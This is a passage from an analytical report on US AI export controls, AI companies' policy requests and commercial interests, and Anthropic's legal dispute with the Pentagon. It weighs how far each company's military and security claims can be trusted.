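The Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the diffusion rule. This removed Google's main complaint and made the other two companies' suggested changes to the rule irrelevant.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July. In its response, Anthropic welcomed faster permits for data centres and power plants, simpler government purchasing, and support for the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for security risks. The plan did not include a 50-gigawatt target. Anthropic was disappointed that the plan did little to make developers publish their safety tests.

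On the same day, President Trump signed an order to promote exports of the American AI "technology stack", meaning chips, models and software sold together. The International Trade Administration, part of the Commerce Department, later asked the public how to carry it out. OpenAI and Google had wanted more help selling abroad.

In April the government required a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, as Anthropic had wanted, but it reversed that decision in July. Anthropic objected that no Chinese chip had memory as fast as the H20's and that Huawei was struggling to make enough chips. It also pointed out that the government's own Action Plan called for denying advanced computing power to adversaries.

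The companies disagreed about state laws. That summer, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic opposed the ban as "too blunt", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Anthropic later supported AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and all three passed. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but OpenAI had acknowledged in its filing that only Congress could override them. The Action Plan made no proposal on copyright, which left that dispute to the courts.

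### Anthropic's later requests

On 2 December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he made a stronger military claim than the March filing had. He said American military leadership might depend on having the best AI, and that a China with equal or better AI would gain "transformative advantages" in national security. This is a level 2 claim on the five-step scale.

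Chhabra also gave figures for the industrial advantage that Amodei had warned about in January 2025, saying China's manufacturing and defence industry was more than twice the size of America's, with over 200 times the shipbuilding capacity. He said the US risked running out of important munitions within weeks of a war starting, so it should prepare its factories now.

He made four recommendations:

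- keep Nvidia's H200, and any chip close to the newer Blackwell generation, out of China;
- persuade allies to match American controls on chip-making equipment, and stop their companies from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories;
- close off remote access to chips, and consider barring Chinese-owned companies from American frontier models, as Anthropic already did;
- agree voluntary standards with allies for trustworthy AI.

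Chhabra's main evidence was a hacking campaign Anthropic had disrupted that September. Hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and the AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. He called this a sign of what was coming in military affairs. But the hackers used an American model, so the campaign is better evidence for controlling who can use frontier models than for building them first.

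Six days after the hearing, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China.

In May 2026, Anthropic asked the government to stop chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad, punish distillation, and promote American AI overseas. The White House had already published a memo on distillation, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill on it. Anthropic also predicted that an "overwhelming AI advantage" would deter aggression, which is another level 2 claim.

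In June, Amodei went further, calling two bills on chips and equipment, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step and asking for safety rules modelled on aviation. Outside evaluators would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a dangerous model's release. In March 2025, Anthropic had wanted the government to learn to run such tests before deciding whether to require them. Amodei also welcomed a recent executive order as a small step towards a larger role for government.

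### The bills in the defence package

In July 2026, members of Congress added MATCH, OVERWATCH and a third bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing condemned the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support grew in the autumn, in what Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* called a "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment". On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

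Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach the bills, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had yet to vote on the package, which would do the following:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
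- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where their advanced chips go.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules.

Anthropic would get less than Chhabra asked for. The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, so the government could still license its sale to China. Negotiators also softened the rules on servicing, so that ASML could keep maintaining restricted machines in China with American permission. If the 18-month ban became law in December 2026, it could lapse in June 2028, the year when Anthropic hopes the American lead will still be growing.

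The bills could still fail. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from that year's defence bill.

### Which requests need a military premise?

For each main request, the table shows the assumption about military advantage behind it, whether the request would make sense without that assumption, and its status as of early December 2026.

| Request | Military premise | Without that premise | Outcome |
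|---|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips from China | A lead in AI brings military superiority (2) | Much weaker | H20 and H200 sales permitted; tighter rules pending |
| Restrict chip-making equipment | The same, and the lead will still matter in several years | Much weaker | Pending |
| Stop distillation | None | Stands, to protect property | White House memo; law pending |
| Protect laboratories from theft | None | Stands | Partly adopted |
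| Test powerful models | None | Stands | Government testing adopted; no legal duty to pass |
| Build 50 gigawatts by 2027 | A delay could cost the US an important lead | Stands, with a later date | Faster permits, no target |
| Use more AI in government | AI helps armed forces (1) | Civilian part stands | Adopted |
| Promote American AI abroad | None | Stands | Adopted |
| Override state laws | None | Stands, as a case for uniform rules | Senate rejected a ban in 2025 |
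| Protect training on copyrighted work | A lead matters to security and depends on this data | An ordinary dispute with authors | Left to the courts |

Chip controls depend most on the military premise, though they can be justified without claiming that a lead would be decisive. Governments restrict exports of night-vision equipment because it helps soldiers, without believing that it wins wars by itself. Those restrictions cost little, but hospitals, banks and online shops also use AI chips, so a ban covering a whole country costs American companies billions of dollars in sales. To justify that cost, the controls have to prevent something worse than a modest improvement in China's weapons.

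Amodei's fear of AI-powered repression would be a reason to keep chips from the Chinese government even if AI had no military use. But it would also apply to other repressive governments, and the US has approved sales of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. So US policy makes more sense as an attempt to hold back a military rival.

Equipment controls work slowly, so the case for them also assumes that the contest with China will last long enough for them to take effect. A Chinese factory that can't buy a new machine today will make fewer chips a few years from now. Chhabra considers equipment controls the most durable source of American leverage, since a country can smuggle or stockpile finished chips more easily than it can replace a whole production line. If powerful AI settled the contest by 2028, much of that leverage would come too late.

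The case for testing models hardly depends on China. Even if the US had no rival, a terrorist could misuse an American model, and Anthropic's work on biological weapons would be just as relevant. An official who doubts everything Amodei has written about drone armies could still support mandatory tests, better laboratory security and better economic data.

### Should American companies sell chips to China?

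The best argument against chip controls is that selling American technology keeps other countries dependent on it. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the US should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to the American technology stack. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which would profit from the sales, has made a similar case.

Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and money. Chinese developers therefore have little reason to switch if they can buy Nvidia chips. A ban forces them to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips and then sell those abroad. On this view, a ban gives up American sales and influence while helping to create the competitor the US most fears.

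OpenAI has applied the same idea to the rest of the world. In an interview quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, Lehane compared the moment with 1944, when the US put the dollar at the centre of world finance. The comparison shows both the appeal and the limits of having other countries depend on the US. The US can punish foreign banks because they need dollars, but its sanctions have also led Russia and China to build payment systems that avoid the dollar.

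Amodei replies that this way of thinking treats AI like the internet or telecommunications. In June 2026 he wrote that AI "resets the whole game board" and compared it to nuclear weapons. If he is right, market share is a poor reason to sell China the means of building AI. But his reply depends on the claim about military power that his critics dispute, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks AI is an important but ordinary product.

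Chhabra's reply avoids this weakness. He argued that China would never accept dependence and would buy American chips only until it could make its own, because its policy is to need nothing from other countries while making them need China. He cited 5G mobile networks, where he said Western suppliers filled the gaps in China's technology until subsidised Chinese companies could push them out.

Some evidence supports him. Beijing began its main chip-industry programmes years before the US restricted advanced AI chips in 2022, so the controls did not start them, though they may have sped them up. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. And when the US allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. A government trying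 to avoid addiction to American chips would do the same. The officials' reluctance also suggests that a ban may deny China less than Anthropic believes, since Beijing was already prepared to go without some of the chips.

Selling chips to China could also weaken American sales elsewhere. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies use American chips at home, so Huawei can export its older chips to poorer countries along with cheap Chinese models. Chhabra advised selling American models, chips and data centres together to friendly countries, and keeping American chips out of Chinese data centres in any country.

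The choice depends heavily on how soon AI will matter in war. Keeping Chinese developers on American software might benefit the United States over ten or fifteen years, while a chip shortage hurts China most in the next two or three, before Huawei can expand. Someone who expects powerful AI by 2028 should therefore worry more about the chips China can buy now, while someone who expects its military effects in the 2040s should worry more about the chip industry China will have built by then.

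## How should commercial interest affect the way these claims are read?

The people who predict that AI will soon matter in war also sell AI. Most of what they have asked the US government to do would help their own companies, and some of it would cost other companies billions of dollars.

### Who gains and who pays?

| Request | Who gains | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | American AI companies, which face weaker Chinese competitors; perhaps Huawei, which faces less competition at home | Nvidia and other chip makers; Chinese developers | For Nvidia in 2025, a $5.5 billion write-down and about $15 billion in lost revenue |
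| Action against distillation | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models others copy | Chinese developers, and customers who want cheap models | Not known |
| Government purchasing | Companies that sell AI to agencies | Taxpayers | Up to $200 million for each of four companies under the 2025 Pentagon contracts |
| Power for data centres | AI companies, builders and utilities | Investors, and perhaps other electricity customers | Very roughly $100 billion for 50 gigawatts of power plants |
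| Mandatory testing | The public, outside evaluators, and companies that already test | Developers of the most powerful models | Not known |

The largest known costs of chip export controls fall on Nvidia. When the US began requiring a licence to sell the H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion of inventory, according to Fortune (2025). TechRadar's *Jensen Huang celebrates lift on some GPU export bans* put the lost revenue at about $15 billion. Anthropic bears almost none of these costs and may benefit from the controls, because they weaken its Chinese competitors and leave more AI chip manufacturing capacity for American customers.

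The Pentagon contracts are small by comparison. In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for military and administrative work (CDAO, 2025), though a company may receive much less. Anthropic has since raised $65 billion from investors in a single round, 325 times that maximum. The contracts' main commercial value is probably that they reassure other agencies and military suppliers that they can safely buy from the same companies.

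The power plant estimate assumes $2 billion per gigawatt, roughly the recent price of a new gas plant. AI companies could pay for the plants themselves, or utilities could spread part of the cost across everyone's electricity bills.

The table leaves out the value of the companies' shares, which may be their largest interest. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), and at $965 billion in the later $65 billion round. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone who believes that powerful AI is a year or two away, and that no great power can do without it, will pay more for those shares, so Anthropic gains from these beliefs even when it asks the government for nothing.

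### What an interest does to a claim

AI company leaders have a commercial interest in arguing that democracies need a decisive lead in AI, but they may still be right. Their interest doesn't make the claim less likely to be true. It does make their support for the claim weaker evidence, because they might have said the same thing if it were false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a one-year lead in AI would bring military superiority. An executive who profits from this claim might make it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing it from the executive should raise the reader's estimate only to about 33%. A specialist with nothing to gain might make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Hearing it from the specialist should raise the estimate to about 63%.

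The estimate is at least 30% in both cases, so a commercial motive doesn't refute the claim. The executive may also offer evidence, such as a count of Huawei's chips, which is equally strong whoever presents it. The motive is a reason to examine that evidence and to ask whether the executive would have said the same thing without a commercial interest.

### Does regulation protect established companies?

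Some critics think Anthropic's warnings are a way of limiting competition. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, accuses the company of stoking fear to obtain rules that would mainly hurt open models. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, also accused it of fearmongering to influence regulators. Amodei rejects the charge and describes Anthropic as a "policy actor" that takes the same positions with politicians of every party.

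Rules can favor large, established companies. A $10 million safety test would take 2% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.02% for a company that earns $50 billion. An established company can also ask the government to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to change.

In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei points out that two state safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic supported both. The exemption is a good answer to concerns about start-ups, but it doesn't fully answer LeCun. Meta is far above the threshold, and it can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Rules that required a developer to do either would favour companies that keep their models closed, as Anthropic does. LeCun's criticism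 is therefore strongest against rules that require continuing control over a model, and weaker against rules that require a test before release, which developers of open models can also carry out.

Protection from domestic competitors can't explain Anthropic's support for chip controls, because the controls hold back Chinese competitors and benefit OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic.

### Did the claims come before the interest?

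Amodei was concerned about AI safety before he co-founded Anthropic. In 2016, while working at Google, he wrote about accidents caused by badly designed AI. This makes it hard to believe that he invented the danger to help Anthropic, although he could still be exaggerating it now.

His claims about military power are harder to date. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalled realising at OpenAI that better models would probably have very serious national security implications. But when he gave this account, he was running a company that sold AI to the government. He published the entente strategy in October 2024, nine months before the Pentagon contract but only a month before Anthropic announced that it would supply defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir. Anthropic and Palantir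 had presumably been talking for some time before the announcement.

Amodei's support for restricting chips does better on this test. He had already called for restrictions in his October 2024 essay, three months before DeepSeek released R1. He told the Council that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to go "toe to toe" with the leading American ones. So Anthropic had little Chinese competition to fear when he first made the argument, though he may have seen it coming.

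The timing of OpenAI's and Google's statements gives more reason for doubt. Altman's article on democratic AI appeared in July 2024, six months after OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its rules. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in the same post where it wrote that democracies should lead in AI. The timing doesn't show that either company was insincere, but both made the argument once military work had become a possible source of revenue.

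### Can anyone check the claims?

Anthropic's figures on chips are specific enough to check, and Epoch AI's separate estimate of Huawei's output agrees with them. Readers will soon know whether the forecast of powerful AI that Anthropic published on its website was right. AISI has tested part of what Amodei says about hacking.

"Robust military superiority" is much less specific. Amodei hasn't said how large a lead it would take, which war the leading side would win, or how soon after gaining the lead. It is hard to think of anything short of a war that could show he was wrong. His passage on nuclear weapons is even harder to check, because he accepts that AI may never defeat a deterrent. That caution is sensible, but it means a failure to find submarines in 2030 wouldn't count against him. Researchers can test only the individual methods he mentions.

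A court ruling against AI companies would test OpenAI's warning about copyright, although it would be hard to separate the ruling's effect from that of other events that year. Altman's 2024 claim that there was "no third option" has, in a way, already been tested, because the common standards he later proposed for the US and China look very much like a third option.

Google's statement that democracies should lead is a value judgement, so no measurement would show whether it is right.

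### What have the speakers given up?

Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing. Amodei replied that the company had held back its first model for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure about safety and didn't want to start a race. He also mentioned its research into the inner workings of models, which had no commercial value for about four years. If his account is right, Anthropic made real sacrifices for safety, but they are little evidence of whether commercial interest affects his views on China or war.

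Anthropic's decision about Chinese customers is more relevant. In September 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred businesses more than 50% owned by companies from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China, wherever they operate. An executive put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", and Amodei later put it at "several hundred million". Anthropic's sales were then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $250 million would have been about 5% of sales.

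The actual loss was probably smaller. A lawyer quoted by TRT World thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, because many Chinese groups were already choosing Chinese models. Anthropic also gave a commercial reason for the ban: such customers could distil its models and then compete with American companies. The ban therefore protected both Anthropic's product and its country, and nobody outside the company can tell which mattered more.

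### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic lost the most when it refused a demand from its own government. By February 2026, the Pentagon was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement, but the Pentagon now insisted that its suppliers accept "any lawful use".

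The Pentagon threatened to stop using Claude, to force Anthropic to comply under the Defense Production Act, or to label the company a supply-chain risk. That label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds, and Amodei wrote that the government had never before applied it to an American company. He added that two of the threats contradicted each other, since the label implied that Claude was a danger and invoking the Act implied that it was essential.

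According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon's new contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing those uses, according to Fortune (2026), and refused to sign.

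The consequences came quickly, and the courts have disagreed about them:

- 27 February: Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to apply the label. Neither cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*.
- March: The Pentagon applied the label under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged one in California and the other in Washington, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.
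- 26 March and 8 April: Judge Rita Lin in California sided with Anthropic, but the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second label while it considered the case, as reported in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).
- August: Lin struck down the first label. She found that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and had no credible threat behind it, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.
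- 25 September: The appeals court upheld the second label by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable and worried that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
- 13 October: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

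The second label was still in effect in late November. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the September ruling for leaving government contractors unsure what might count as a risk. CCIA is a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, which have both invested in Anthropic, so it isn't neutral either.

Anthropic estimated during a lawsuit that the label had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A large figure helps its case, but the loss was clearly greater than one contract worth up to $200 million. Amodei's statement lists the threats, so he knew what he was risking. His decision to take that risk is the best evidence that he means what he says about limiting democratic governments.

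The refusal is much weaker evidence for Amodei's claims about a decisive lead. He and the Pentagon agreed that AI was vital for defeating America's adversaries, and he offered to keep supplying it. He also left open the possibility of fully autonomous weapons. He objected that current AI is too unreliable for them and that proper safeguards don't exist yet, but he offered to help with the research. A company that feared bad publicity if its product killed the wrong people might have refused for the same reason. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's sacrifice was also limited because the company supplies Claude through Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants.

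OpenAI and Google have made sacrifices too, but for other causes. Google gave up most of its Chinese search business in 2010 when it stopped censoring results, and in 2018 it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after employees protested. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, though the Chinese government blocks it anyway. Neither company is known to have sacrificed much for its recent position that democracies should lead in AI.

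### Do they speak against their own interest?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explained why Anthropic seldom discussed the benefits of AI. He wrote that companies that do so can sound like propagandists, and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a finance expression for promoting an investment you own.

Amodei's warning was about praising AI, but a company can also promote its own interests by describing a danger if it sells the remedy. If the danger is a Chinese lead, the remedy is better American AI, which Anthropic sells. His reluctance to advertise AI's benefits therefore gives readers little reassurance about his military claims.

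In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked those he feared might use AI to seize power, from most to least worrying: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He wrote that a company might use its products to brainwash millions of customers, and he doubted that ordinary corporate governance was good enough to prevent abuses. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability.

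Few chief executives write about their own industry in this way, and doing so invites regulation that Anthropic would have to obey. But it also suggests that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful, which investors may like to hear. In the same essay, Amodei answered people who had told him to keep quiet by noting that Anthropic's valuation had grown more than sixfold in the year it had been publicly disagreeing with government policy. His frankness had therefore cost the company little so far, though this changed a month later when Trump banned its products.

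Altman's doubts about export controls go partly against OpenAI's commercial interest, since the company would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. But OpenAI also wants to build data centres and find customers around the world, which is easier when chips move freely. Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would test Google's models, but the industry would fund it, and Google has also asked for federal law to override stricter state rules. Both proposals would leave the companies free to sell their best models once the models had passed testing.

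### Who else agrees, and what do they want?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has the opposite interest on chip controls. In May 2025 he warned of a "tremendous loss" if American companies were shut out of a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion, Lim (2025) reported in *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'*. Two weeks later he called the controls "a failure". Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since President Biden took office, according to Fortune. In December 2026 Huang still opposed the restrictions, arguing that they help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*.

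A commercial motive doesn't refute either Huang or Amodei. But Nvidia's loss of market share mainly shows that the controls hurt Nvidia. Chinese buyers may have turned to Huawei and still ended up with much less computing power than they wanted. The controls could therefore help Huawei's business and slow down Chinese AI. Huang and Amodei would then both be right about the facts but still disagree about which effect matters more.

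Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) agree with Huang that American pressure could speed up the move to Chinese chips. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and wants the controls lifted. It would have less reason to condemn the controls if it thought they helped China more than they hurt it, though governments also protest for the sake of appearances.

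Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 in a scandal that also drew attention to how American chips reach China (PBS News, *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access*, 2026). The Commerce Department then finalised a new rule on AI exports (Combs, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though the US had approved the sales. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was making "major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Huang was back in charge by early December.

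Nvidia had just reported a 103% rise in quarterly revenue, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026). The quarter ended before sales to China stopped, but such growth suggests that Nvidia can afford to lose the Chinese market more easily than Huang's 2025 warnings implied.

The scandal also produced evidence against Amodei's claim in January that chip controls "appear to mostly just work". *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is about a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. The controls may still have kept out several times as many. But if the estimate is right, Amodei was too confident about enforcement, and Huang's company earned money from chips that the controls were supposed to stop.

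Few judges of these claims are completely disinterested. When Google agrees with Anthropic, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google owns part of Anthropic. The AI Security Institute sells no products, but it depends on AI companies for early access to their models. Its findings are still more persuasive than a company's own, because it publishes its testing methods and has no shares to sell.

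### Which claims survive?

The table applies the five tests to the main claims.

| Claim | Older than the interest? | Checkable? | Cost to the speaker | Against the speaker's interest? | Support from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: chip controls slow down Chinese AI | Mostly | Yes | Small | No | Good, with doubts about enforcement |
| Amodei: better AI gives an advantage in hacking | Unclear | Yes | None | No | Good |
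| Amodei: democracies must limit their own use of AI | Unclear | Partly | Large | Yes | Fairly good |
| Amodei: a lead could bring decisive military superiority | Unclear | Barely | Small | No | Divided |
| Amodei: AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent | Unclear | Barely | None | No | Divided |
| OpenAI: the race is over without free use of copyrighted work | No | Partly | None | No | Weak |
| Google: democracies should lead in AI | No | No, a value judgement | Small | No | Wide |
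| Huang: chip controls are a failure | No | Yes | None | No | Divided |

Readers can accept the claims about chips and hacking even if they completely distrust Amodei, because other people have counted the chips and tested the models. The case for limiting democratic governments remains credible despite Anthropic's commercial interest, because the company lost a great deal of business by acting on it.

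OpenAI's claim about copyright has the least support. OpenAI asked for something that would save it money. Anthropic would save money too, but it asked for nothing similar in its own filing.

Amodei's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive rest partly on his authority, since he has seen models and research results that the public hasn't. He expected steady improvement from larger models years before most people did, which is some reason to take his forecasts seriously. But each forecast also supports the price of Anthropic's shares, and the evaluators who have seen some of the same evidence were less certain what it meant.

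The claims about decisive superiority and nuclear deterrence rely most on Amodei's authority, which is weakest on those subjects. Evidence that he is sincere doesn't help much, because he could believe what he has written about missile submarines and still be wrong. His training is in biology and AI. The experts on how well submarines hide are naval officers and sonar engineers, and most of what they know is secret.
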